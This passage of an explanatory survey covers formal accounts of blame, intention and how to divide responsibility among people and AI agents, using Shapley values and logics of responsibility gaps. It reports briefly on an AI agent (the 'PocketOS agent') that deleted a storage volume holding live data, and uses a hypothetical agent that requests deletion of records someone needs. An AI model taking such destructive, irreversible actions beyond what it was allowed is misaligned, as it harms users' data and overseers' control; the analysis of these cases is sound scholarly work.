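For agents who are responsible, he also defines a degree. It adds two quantities: how much the best alternative would have reduced the chance of the outcome, and α times how much it would have reduced the agent's chance of causing it, where α is a weight that the modeller chooses. The results for the first employee are:

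| Measure | One-approval rule | Two-approval rule | One-approval rule, if she is certain her colleague will approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of blame | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Blameworthiness before costs | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Beckers's degree | 0.02 + 0.20α | 0.18 + 0.18α | 0.20α |

If α is positive, her certainty doesn't excuse her completely, but the definition doesn't specify how large α should be. With α at 0.1, she scores 0.04 under the one-approval rule and about 0.20 under the two-approval rule. The one-approval rule would give her the higher score only if α were above 8.

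### Acting for a reason

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a person can intend a death and still have a blameworthiness of 0. In a story adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, a man named Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Jones knew for certain that Black would succeed, poisoning Smith did not raise the chance of Smith's death. Yet Jones wanted Smith dead and acted for that reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention separately and leave open how to combine it with blameworthiness in an overall judgement.

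Attempts to define intention formally have a poor reputation. A well-known textbook on multi-agent systems calls them "the road to hell", as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) recalls. The approach in the 2018 paper is to suppose that the agent gets an effect for free and see whether it still has a reason to act. An agent intends to affect a variable X by doing a if

expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of some alternative b, with X held at the value a would give it

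Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, and it would also kill Sibella, who is having lunch with Rufus. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, so he intends Rufus's death. He would still plant it if only Sibella were going to die anyway, so her death is a side effect. If he wanted both dead, he would still have a reason to act when only one of them was going to die anyway. The definition therefore uses the smallest group of effects that would remove his reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway. It then takes the intended result to be the best one he thinks possible, so a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation still intended to cure the patient.

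Whether an agent intended an outcome depends on how the modeller divides events into variables. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one person and stop. The bystander intends the collision but not the person's death if the model gives them separate variables, and intends both if one variable covers them.

The PocketOS agent presents the same difficulty. If it deleted the storage volume to clear the credential mismatch, it intended the deletion as a means. Whether it also intended to destroy the live data depends on whether the modeller treats deleting the volume and destroying the data as one event. The agent's explanation that it expected to affect only staging would, if true, be a reason to treat them as separate events.

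Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in how the 2018 definition picks out the intended result. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and whose goal is to keep people watching. Its best result would be a user who falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot bring this about. By that definition, the algorithm intends only this result and does not intend for users who are awake to keep watching, even though that is why it shows them addictive videos.

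Their own definition holds outcomes fixed only in the circumstances where the agent's choice made a difference. They prove that, under this definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes according to its own model of the world. Like the 2018 version, the definition excludes side effects, even ones the agent was sure would happen. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money does not intend the passengers' deaths in this sense, though the law can treat the deaths as indirectly intended. This seriously limits the definition's use for AI accidents, where the harm will often be a side effect of an ordinary task.

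### Reading beliefs and aims off a machine

All these definitions need the agent's probabilities, and intention and the cost term also need its utilities, meaning how much it values each result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that real agents don't have complete sets of either. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, built a program that infers both from past decisions, assuming that agents choose an option more often the more it benefits them. In a survey about trolley problems, the values it learned for different people's lives closely matched how often respondents' choices saved those people, though Hammond and Belle note that this comparison favours the method.

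Their program did less well with data from more than 1,000 players of a management game. The strategies players used most often were not clearly the ones that made them happiest, and the values the program learned mostly reflected how common each result was. It can be hard to tell whether an agent chose badly or wanted something else.

An AI agent might ask to delete records that someone needs because it thinks nobody needs them, or because it gives no weight to anyone's needs. The company's log would look the same in both cases, although the first is a mistake and the second is a bad aim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers are often unsure of both a system's beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two fit what it does. Bellot, Richens and Everitt proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) that there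 are limits to how well an agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do in new settings, even if a model of the world guides its behaviour.

Investigators can learn more by changing a system's situation than by watching it. Ward and colleagues turned their definition of intention into a test, in which investigators guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. In a video game called CoinRun, a program learned to run to the end of each level, where there was always a coin. When researchers placed a coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so it was not running there to collect the coin. A program trained with coins in varied places did change course. Ward and colleagues prove that the test gives the same result as the definition based on the agent's own beliefs, provided that the agent always adapts in the best possible way and changes course only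 when it gains by it.

Language models meet that condition only roughly, and guaranteeing an outcome for them is harder. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, that a user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. It urged the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it gave the first answer in order to get the user help.

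But the test failed on a request to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The paper suggests that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until he named the explosive, or that the name made it weigh harmlessness more heavily. Either way, the added sentence changed how GPT-4 judged the request, as well as making it certain that the user would know how to make C-4.

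A company could run a cleaner version of the test by rerunning its own agent's decision in a copy of its systems, which is impossible with a human employee's decision. If the agent stops asking to delete records once there is plenty of free storage, freeing storage was probably its reason. If it still asks when the needed records are already gone, losing them was probably not its reason.

Researchers can also look inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate small grids with walls. They trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity, and the classifier identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed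 one. Evidence of this kind could support a defence of honest mistake.

This is still far from proof, because the real grid usually predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one, and editing the internal activity did not reliably change the model's behaviour. The model's aims were also not entirely clear. In 17% of runs in one version of the task, it picked up a key that opened nothing, perhaps because keys mean progress in most games.

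Words such as "belief" and "intention" may not apply to AI agents at all. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies a legal definition by the philosopher Antony Duff, in which a person intends a result if she wants it, believes that her act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. In a program trained by trial and error, the reward can stand in for wanting. But the paper concedes that a program with no model of what its actions lead to may have nothing that can properly be called a belief.

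Lawyers may not need to settle whether AI agents have intentions. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites an argument by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin that courts can ascribe intentions to AI agents that have none, and judge the agents' conduct by objective standards. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose tracing fault to the people who built and used a system by treating its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safety features as a proxy for care. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure.

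A modeller can similarly substitute the probabilities a careful agent would have had into the formulas for blame and blameworthiness, as with the doctor. This works less well for intention, because a careful agent's reasons don't show why this agent acted as it did.

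## Dividing responsibility into shares

A company that has to split a $90,000 loss among the parties that caused it needs shares that add up to the full amount. Degrees of responsibility, blame and blameworthiness do not add up to a fixed total, so they cannot serve as those shares.

Under the one-approval rule, nothing would have happened without the agent's request, whereas a refusal by just one employee would not have saved the records. Equal shares, the simplest division, would ignore this difference. Most formal proposals account for such differences with cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group produces together. The modeller assigns a value to every coalition, meaning any subset of the parties. In the approval example, the value v(S) of a coalition S can be the harm that would have occurred if its members had acted as they did and everyone else had held back,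 the agent by not asking and the employees by refusing.

If someone needs the records, the one-approval rule gives a value of 1 to every coalition that contains the agent and at least one employee. The two-approval rule gives a value of 1 only to the coalition of all three parties. Every other coalition has a value of 0 under either rule.

### Counting orders

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is calculated by imagining that the parties join the coalition one at a time. A party's share is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which its arrival changes the harm from 0 to 1. These orders are used only for averaging and do not represent who actually approved first.

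| Order of joining | Who tips the harm: one-approval rule | Who tips the harm: two-approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, first employee, second employee | First employee | Second employee |
| Agent, second employee, first employee | Second employee | First employee |
| First employee, agent, second employee | Agent | Second employee |
| Second employee, agent, first employee | Agent | First employee |
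| First employee, second employee, agent | Agent | Agent |
| Second employee, first employee, agent | Agent | Agent |

Under the one-approval rule, the agent therefore has a share of 2/3 and each employee has 1/6. Under the two-approval rule, each party has 1/3. The agent's part of the $90,000 would be $60,000 under the first rule and $30,000 under the second.

Ten parties can join in more than 3.6 million orders, so the usual formula groups the orders by the coalition S that party i joins:

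share of i = sum over coalitions S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parties and |S| is the number of parties in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds by joining them.

The Banzhaf index replaces the first bracket with 1/2^(n − 1), which gives every coalition the same weight. The index is therefore the fraction of coalitions of the other parties that would cause the harm only if i joined. Penrose introduced it in 1946 and Banzhaf reintroduced it in 1968 to measure how likely one voter is to be decisive, according to *The algebraic structures of social organizations* (2025).

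The agent and the second employee can form four coalitions, counting the empty one. Under the one-approval rule, the first employee brings about the harm only when she joins the coalition containing just the agent, so her index is 1/4. The second employee's index is also 1/4, and the agent's is 3/4. The three indices add up to 5/4, so a company that used them to divide a $90,000 loss would collect $112,500. Under the two-approval rule, each party's index is 1/4, and the company would collect only $67,500.

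The Shapley value always divides the whole loss, but the shares depend on which parties the modeller includes. Suppose the company decides that only people can be responsible and treats the agent's request as a background condition. Each employee then has a share of 1/2 under both rules. Under the one-approval rule, her share has tripled from 1/6, although she did nothing different. If the modeller instead keeps the agent and also counts the need for the records (W) as a party, the agent and W each get 5/12 under that rule, and each employee's share falls from 1/6 to 1/12. Each employee's degree of responsibility under the one-approval rule would stay at 1/2 whichever parties are included, because that measure doesn't divide the loss among them.

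### The axioms behind the shares

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only division that satisfies a few reasonable-looking conditions, or axioms. Two of them are enough to determine the shares under the two-approval rule. Symmetry requires equal shares for parties in the same position, and efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole harm. All three parties are in the same position, so each must get 1/3.

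The one-approval rule takes a little more work. For zeros and ones, max(R1, R2) equals R1 + R2 − R1 × R2, so with W at 1 the equation for harm becomes

H = A × R1 + A × R2 − A × R1 × R2

Each product can be treated as a separate harm that requires all of its factors. Two more axioms are now enough to determine the shares: a party that makes no difference to a harm gets none of it, and a party's share of a sum of harms is the sum of its shares of each harm. The agent gets half of each of the first two products minus a third of the last, so its share is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. Each employee's share is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* interprets the axiom about sums as the legal principle that the division of compensation should not depend on whether a court handles several damages separately or together.

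Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use a shorter list that keeps efficiency and symmetry and adds strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity requires that if a party contributes at least as much to every coalition in one case as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first case. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. The Banzhaf index satisfies symmetry and strong monotonicity but not efficiency.

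Efficiency is also the axiom that most clearly involves a moral choice. It is hard to object to when the total is a bill that someone has to pay. But for blame, it implies that wrongdoers reduce one another's responsibility. If ten people jointly commit a murder, each has a share of 1/10, and recruiting an eleventh reduces it to 1/11. Friedenberg and Halpern note that the philosopher David Cooper would probably reject the axiom. He compared some collective wrongs to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient accounts for a particular part of the flavour.

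The law does not always divide responsibility. Under joint and several liability, an injured party can recover the full amount from any one of the wrongdoers, who must then try to recover some of it from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern interpret this as a rule about penalties, which serve purposes besides reflecting blame. They expect shares of blame to matter when the wrongdoers divide the cost among themselves.

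### Blaming a group first

Friedenberg and Halpern address the problem of the fishermen who each escape blame, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had left open. In their version, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more of the fishermen overfish. Friedenberg and Halpern compare what the group did with what it could have achieved by coordinating. They use the same formula as for one person, except that d is now how much coordination would have reduced the chance of harm, and the costs are the group's, including the cost of getting organised. Fishermen with no common language would be barely blameworthy, because the cost of organising them would be too high, but they would be very blameworthy if a cheap system of fines would have worked. Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members.

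Applied to the two employees, this method reverses an earlier result. Suppose that coordinating costs nothing, and use the first employee's beliefs. Under the one-approval rule, her approval makes the chance of harm 20%. She could have reduced it to 18% by refusing alone, her colleague could not have reduced it at all, and together they could have reduced it to 0. The group's blameworthiness is 0.20, and her share is the average of what she adds when she joins first and when she joins second:

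(0.02 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.11

Under the two-approval rule, the chance of harm is 18% and either employee could have reduced it to 0, so her share is (0.18 + 0) / 2 = 0.09. Her individual blameworthiness was 0.02 under the one-approval rule and 0.18 under the two-approval rule. Dividing the group's blame therefore removes most of the excuse that a redundant colleague provides, but it also removes the reason to think the two-approval rule makes a careless reviewer more blameworthy.

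The shares add up to the group's figure only if the modeller uses one set of beliefs for everyone. Under the one-approval rule, the first employee's share is 0.11 and her colleague's is 0.09 when both are calculated from her beliefs. His share is 0.11 when calculated from his own beliefs, which mirror hers. If the company judges each employee by their own beliefs, the shares add up to 0.22, although the group's figure is 0.20.

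Friedenberg and Halpern also give the example of a seven-member committee voting on a bill that needs four votes to pass. Five members vote no. One of the five believed that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that any n members could use social pressure to raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points. Given her beliefs, the whole committee's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. Hers rises to 0.120 if changing her own vote would have cost her 500 units instead of 2,000. If she believed that pressure added only 3n points, the committee's blameworthiness falls to 0.317, but hers rises slightly, to 0.079, because her own vote then matters more. Even a member who voted yes has a blameworthiness of 0.022, since she could have pressured the others.

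### When doing better brings more blame

Each party in these examples acts once. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers agents that act repeatedly towards a common goal. It models them with a multi-agent Markov decision process, in which every agent chooses an action at each step, and their combined actions determine a reward and the probability of each possible next state. An agent's policy is its probability of taking each action in each state. J is the expected total reward from the agents' policies, with later rewards counting for less.

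The total to be divided is the group's inefficiency, the gap between the best achievable J and the actual one. Each coalition's value is the improvement its members could have made on their own:

Δ(S) = J(best policies for S, others unchanged) − J(actual policies)

This replaces the harm a coalition would have caused with the harm it could have prevented. The switch does not change the Shapley or Banzhaf figures in the approval example.

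Triantafyllou and colleagues want a blame rule to satisfy symmetry and efficiency, and to give nothing to an agent that makes no difference. They also list several further properties:

- Validity: the total blame never exceeds the inefficiency.
- Rationality: no group gets more blame than the improvement it could have made alone.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent that improves the joint result, while the others keep their policies, never gets more blame for it.
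- Blackstone consistency: an agent never gets more blame just because the investigator is unsure how the agents behave.

No rule can combine performance monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and zero blame for agents that make no difference. The proof uses an example in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. Their joint reward is 0 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 2 or if one chooses 2 and the other 0, and 0.9 otherwise. If both choose 0, either could have raised the reward to 2 by switching to 2, so they split the inefficiency of 2 equally and get 1 each. If the first agent chooses 1 instead, the reward rises to 0.9 and the inefficiency falls to 1.1. The second agent can no longer improve the reward, so it gets no blame and the first agent gets all 1.1. The first agent's blame has risen even though its new choice increased the reward, which violates performance monotonicity.

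The value 1.1 is defensible as a verdict on what happened, because only the first agent could still have done better. But it is a bad penalty, because it punishes a partial improvement. An agent that had tried only 0 and 1 and wanted to minimise its own blame would settle on 0, which earns nothing.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule called average participation as a compromise. It takes the improvement each possible group could have made, splits it equally among the group's pivotal members (those who make a difference to at least one coalition), and averages over all groups. In the example just given, the first agent's blame falls from 1 to about 0.73 when that agent improves. The other 0.37 of the inefficiency is assigned to nobody. The rule is not efficient, and it guarantees performance monotonicity only between cases with the same pivotal agents.

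The approval example shows how much the rules differ. Marginal contribution, another rule in the paper, assigns each agent blame for the improvement it could have made alone, which amounts to the but-for test.

| Rule | One-approval: agent | One-approval: each employee | One-approval: total | Two-approval: each party | Two-approval: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
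| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Average participation | 1/3 | 4/21 | 5/7 | 1/3 | 1 |

The paper's experiments were small simulations. In one, an agent crossed a grid of 64 squares, some of which carried penalties, and a second agent could override its moves by accepting a penalty. The second agent had been trained to intervene based on an assumption about how often the first would follow the best route. The pair did best when that assumption was correct, so a rule that rewards performance should have given the second agent the least blame in that case. Marginal contribution and average participation did this, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical for two agents, did not.

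In the other simulation, four agents kept making a choice that earned a penalty, and the researchers varied how many had to choose differently to avoid it. When one was enough, marginal contribution assigned more blame than the total inefficiency. When two were needed, marginal contribution assigned no blame and the Banzhaf index assigned too much. The Shapley value always assigned blame exactly equal to the inefficiency. Average participation never assigned too much, but it assigned less as the task required more cooperation.

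An investigator usually has to estimate the agents' policies from records. Plugging these estimates directly into the Shapley formula tended to over-blame agents, and more so as the estimates got worse. Triantafyllou and colleagues restored Blackstone consistency by giving each agent the lowest blame it would receive under any plausible set of policies. This protects innocent agents, but it leaves more of the total blame unassigned and weakens the incentive to behave well. Rules that assigned more blame were generally less robust to estimation errors.

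All these rules judge agents by results alone. The paper describes a driver who runs a stop sign and then cannot avoid a collision, which another driver could probably have avoided by speeding. The rules would blame the second driver more, although the first broke the law. Triantafyllou and colleagues accept this as a limitation and see their approach as a complement to rule-based judgements.

### Splitting a bill for damages

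Courts have to divide harm between wrongdoers. In *How to share joint liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) assign each group of wrongdoers a value equal to its potential damage, the damage it would have caused without the others. Suppose one company's faulty agent destroys records worth $60,000. A second company then botches the repair and destroys another $40,000 worth, which would have been safe without the first failure. The potential damage is $60,000 for the first company alone, nothing for the second alone, and $100,000 for both.

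The Shapley value splits the last $40,000 of damage equally, because both companies were necessary for it, so the first company pays $80,000 and the second $20,000. If a court thinks the second company's conduct was three times as bad, it could use a weighted Shapley value, which drops symmetry and splits the $40,000 in the ratio 1 to 3, so the companies pay $70,000 and $30,000. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) argues that this corresponds to the two steps recommended in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential American summary of injury law, in which a court apportions damage first by causation and then by responsibility.

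Dehez and Ferey call a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it. Here, the second company could object to paying more than $40,000, since the damage would have been only $40,000 lower without it. The first cannot reasonably ask to pay less than the $60,000 in damage it would have caused alone. The acceptable judgments are exactly those that some choice of weights produces. Any figure a court picks in this range therefore implies a weighting of the two companies' misconduct, even if the court did not intend one.

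That result depends on harms that build on one another. Under the one-approval rule, each employee could object to paying anything, because the records would have been lost even without her approval. The only division that nobody could object to in this sense charges the AI agent for the whole loss, so the Shapley value, which charges each employee 1/6, does not qualify. The agent has no money, so a company or person would have to pay its share, and the formula does not determine who.

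### Following an effect through agents and steps

Recent papers extend the Shapley value to systems in which chance matters or one act influences many later ones. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) considers two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If neither brakes, they crash. Braking gives the first car an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance, and either car stopping prevents the crash. A coalition's value is the probability of a crash if its members act as they did and the other agents do their best to avoid it.

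Suppose neither car brakes. The values are 1 for both cars together, 0.6 for the first alone, 0.2 for the second alone, and 0.12 for neither. The 0.12 is the risk that would have remained whatever the cars did, which leaves 0.88 to divide. The first car's share is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. The first car's share is larger because it was better able to stop.

This follows the intuition that responsibility grows with ability, but it gives manufacturers an incentive to fit worse brakes, which could reduce their cars' share of responsibility for such crashes. If the second car had perfect brakes and still did not use them, its share would rise from 0.24 to 0.60, and the first car's would fall to 0.40.

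An act can also cause harm through how others respond to it. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinician and an AI system treating a patient with sepsis. In one failed case, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10. Their method attributed 54.4% of the override's effect to changes in the patient's condition and 45.6% to what the clinician and the AI would have done differently afterwards. It then used the Shapley value to divide the second part between the clinician and the AI.

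Dividing responsibility this way is meant to refine blame. A clinician could be expected to foresee how a drug would affect the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI system would respond. If the AI's part is removed, the clinician bears 73.5% of the blame for the decision instead of all of it. The study also examined 8,728 alternative actions in failed cases, measuring the effects that passed through the clinician and through the AI separately. The sum of these two effects differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%, which is why the study uses the Shapley value.

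A clinician who always followed the AI transmitted none of the effect, but that would be a poor reason to excuse a reviewer who never checks the AI's output. The percentages also depend on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise, which records of actual treatment cannot confirm.

When an agent is built on a language model, an investigator can sometimes rerun the events. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) takes a failed run, has the model redo one step, and lets it continue from there many times to see how often the failure recurs. Redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a second attempt still makes a clear difference. If an agent decides to issue an improper refund and then issues it, this method usually identifies the decision rather than the payment.

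That method cannot handle two mistakes that cause a failure only in combination. Each mistake looks fully responsible if the investigator keeps the other in place while testing it, but can look irrelevant if both vary. Shah therefore also estimates Shapley values for the steps, using a random sample of orders. In an artificial test with two such mistakes and a third, irrelevant step, the estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, against a true total of 0.91. This is a useful check of the arithmetic, but on a very easy case. The tool also needs simulated versions of any action with lasting effects, such as deleting records, because it must repeat the action many times.

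Every rerun needs a baseline for what the agent would have done instead. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, divide the credit for a result among an agent's successive actions to train it better, and want to separate skill from luck. If a coin toss decides the reward regardless of the agent's last action, that action should get no credit. Their method compares each action with a baseline policy, which can be random behaviour, a fixed reference policy or the agent's own usual behaviour, which they use for training.

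The choice of baseline can decide how blame is divided. The shares of 1/6 under the one-approval rule assume that each employee's baseline is to refuse. If the baseline is instead her usual behaviour, and both employees approve 90% of requests, each employee's share of the harm falls to less than 0.002 and nearly all of the responsibility goes to the agent. An employee's share shrinks as her usual approval rate rises, because her approval then differs less from the baseline.

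## When nobody, or everybody, is responsible

The Shapley value always divides the whole harm among the parties. Logicians who study group decisions often use an all-or-nothing test instead. They count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did. Under this test, a harm can have no responsible party, or several who are each fully responsible.

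The test comes from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt formulated this principle in 1969 in order to attack it, using stories like the one about Jones and Black. Logicians have built on it anyway, and they read "could have done otherwise" strictly, to mean that the person could have guaranteed a different outcome.

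Suppose someone needs the records, and the two employees decide without seeing each other's decisions. Under the one-approval rule, neither employee could have guaranteed that the records would survive, because the other might have approved. Only the AI agent could have done so, by not asking, so if the company considers the agent ineligible, there is a responsibility gap. Under the two-approval rule, the agent and both employees could each have saved the records alone, so all three are responsible. This diffusion of responsibility lets each of them blame the other two.

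When both employees approve, these verdicts match the but-for test. They differ when only the first employee approves under the one-approval rule. Her approval is then a but-for cause of the harm, because her colleague refused. She is still not responsible in the strategic sense, because she could not have stopped him from approving had he chosen to.

### Seeing to an outcome

Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, uses a case from Montana to show a gap in the strategic sense of responsibility. In 1984 a court sentenced Barry Beach to 100 years in prison for murder, and 30 years later his lawyer petitioned for clemency. The governor could grant it only if the state's clemency board recommended release. If the board refused, it would plainly have kept Beach in prison. But nobody would be responsible in the strategic sense, because neither the board nor the governor could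 have guaranteed his release without the other's agreement.

Logicians therefore also use a second sense of responsibility, in which an agent sees to an outcome by guaranteeing that it happens. This is harder to define when people act in turn. Shi requires that the agent makes the move that rules out every other outcome, and also that the agent could have guaranteed the outcome from the start and never lost that power. The second condition excludes a doctor who neglects a dangerously ill patient for six days and cures him on the seventh. She deserves little credit for the cure, since he could have died in the meantime. The board meets both conditions if it refuses the petition, and the governor meets them if he rejects the board's recommendation.

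Shi proved that when only two agents act in turn, at least one of them is responsible in one sense or the other for any outcome that was not inevitable. With three agents, it is possible that none of them is. In December 2014 Montana's legislature took up a bill to let the governor grant clemency alone. If it had rejected the bill and the board had then refused the petition, the board would no longer have seen to Beach's imprisonment, because the legislature could have taken the decision away from it. Nobody would have been responsible in either sense. The House actually approved the bill, and the governor freed Beach in November 2015.

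The same thing can happen under the one-approval rule if the employees decide in turn and the first approves. She saw to the deletion if the model begins with her decision, but not if it begins with the agent's request, because she had no power to delete anything until the agent asked. In the second case, the agent is the only responsible party, and a company that considers it ineligible has a gap again.

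### Why closing every gap takes a dictator

Unlike the gap that Matthias described, some responsibility gaps come from the decision rule alone, even when every participant is a competent adult. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, work out which rules avoid such gaps. They use the strategic sense of responsibility and consider yes-or-no decisions that can take several stages, where several people can act at once at each stage.

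A mechanism is gap-free if somebody is responsible for every outcome it can produce, including the good ones. The approval example fails this standard under both rules:

| What happens | One-approval rule | Two-approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not ask | Records survive: nobody responsible | Records survive: nobody responsible |
| The agent asks, both refuse | Records survive: both employees | Records survive: nobody responsible |
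| The agent asks, one approves | Harm: agent | Records survive: nobody responsible |
| The agent asks, both approve | Harm: agent | Harm: agent and both employees |

The American procedure for launching Minuteman missiles has the same structure as the two-approval rule. The president gives the order, and two officers must then turn their keys together. All three are responsible for a launch. If the country is under attack and an officer refuses to turn his key, nobody is responsible for the failure to respond, because no single person could have guaranteed a launch.

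Naumov and Tao call someone a dictator at a given point if that person can force either outcome from there. An elected dictatorship is a mechanism in which every path from the start to an outcome passes through such a point, though the dictator can differ between paths. They proved that if everyone knows what has happened so far, a mechanism is gap-free exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

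The first half of the proof covers paths that pass through a dictator, who could have forced the opposite outcome and so is responsible for the actual one. The second half covers paths with no dictator and starts from the earliest point at which anyone can guarantee an outcome. If there is no such point, nobody could have prevented the outcome, and the path ends in a gap. Otherwise, suppose one person can guarantee a yes at that point. She cannot also guarantee a no, because she is not a dictator, and events can unfold so that she gets her yes without ever gaining the power to force a no. Nobody else could have forced a no after that point, because two people cannot guarantee opposite outcomes at the same time. Nobody could have forced one earlier either, so nobody is responsible for the yes.

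A company could use this result by letting a supervisor either settle each request alone or refer it to the two employees. Naumov and Tao describe a university dean with the same choice, who can decide a question himself or pass it to a committee. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because he could have forced either answer himself.

The theorem depends on there being only two outcomes. Suppose the options are to delete, keep or archive the records. One employee rules out an option and a second chooses between the other two. The second could always have prevented the result, so there is no gap, but neither employee could have forced every result.

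Whether someone is responsible also depends on what they know. If Alice holds out a long straw and a short one, Bob can win by drawing the long one, but he doesn't know which it is. It seems wrong to hold him responsible for drawing the short straw. Naumov and Tao therefore hold an agent responsible only if the agent had a strategy that they knew would prevent the outcome. An employee who has to delete one of two storage volumes, without knowing which holds live data, is in Bob's position unless she can refuse, since she knows that deleting neither is safe.

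Under this stricter requirement, gap-free mechanisms and elected dictatorships no longer match exactly. A mechanism is still gap-free if every path passes through someone who knows how to force either outcome, but some gap-free mechanisms do not meet this condition. For those, Naumov and Tao could show only that every path passes through someone who could force either outcome and knows how to force at least one. This weaker condition does not rule out gaps. For example, if Bob can also withdraw from the draw, he knows how to lose and has a move that would win, yet nobody is responsible if he picks the wrong straw.

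### Diffusion and the order of decisions

Avoiding diffusion leads to a similar result. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao prove that if people act in turn and know all the earlier moves, any mechanism without diffusion is an elected dictatorship, however many outcomes are possible. If only two people take part, one of them must be a dictator from the start.

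The proof replaces the mechanism with the smallest one that leaves everybody's powers unchanged, for example by merging consecutive moves by the same person. If the last person to move in this smaller version could prevent an outcome that somebody else could have prevented earlier, both would be responsible for it. Without diffusion, then, earlier moves can only determine who moves last, and that person chooses from all the outcomes.

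For yes-or-no decisions made in turn, the two theorems together imply that a mechanism without diffusion also has no gaps. A mechanism without gaps can still have diffusion, however. Under the US Constitution, Congress, if counted as a single agent, can force either outcome by rejecting a bill or overriding a veto, so there is never a gap. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override him, both are responsible for its failure, because either could have made it law. The theorem does not cover a majority vote by paper ballot, because people do not vote in turn. Such a vote avoids diffusion without a dictator, but only because no single voter is ever responsible.

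Companies will care more about who is responsible for losing records than for saving them. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) counts only harmful outcomes and shows that the order of decisions can then greatly affect who is responsible. In its example, a salsa team will be disqualified unless a woman and a man turn up in the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles each own red, white and blue costumes. They choose separately and arrive in three different colours. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so none of them is responsible for the disqualification.

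If Ann chooses first, followed by Bob and then Charles, both men are responsible for a disqualification because each could have matched her. If the men choose first and Ann last, only she is responsible, because she can always match one of them, while neither man can guarantee a match before she has chosen. Having Ann choose last therefore removes the gap without creating diffusion.

Having the employees decide in turn closes only part of the responsibility gap. Suppose only two employees are eligible under the one-approval rule. If the first refuses and the second approves, the second is responsible, since he could have saved the records. But if the first approves, neither is responsible, because the second can do nothing and the first could not have guaranteed the records' survival when the second might have approved anyway. Taking turns also cannot remove the diffusion of responsibility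 under the two-approval rule, because anyone who could guarantee the records' safety without seeing the others' choices can still do so after seeing them.

### How hard the problems are to detect

A company with two reviewers can check every combination of decisions by hand, but with twenty reviewers there are more than a million combinations. Shi showed that checking is fast relative to the size of a decision tree written out in full, but the tree can be enormous. Jiang and Naumov instead assume that the rule is a compact logical formula, like the equations for H, and that each person acts once in a fixed order.

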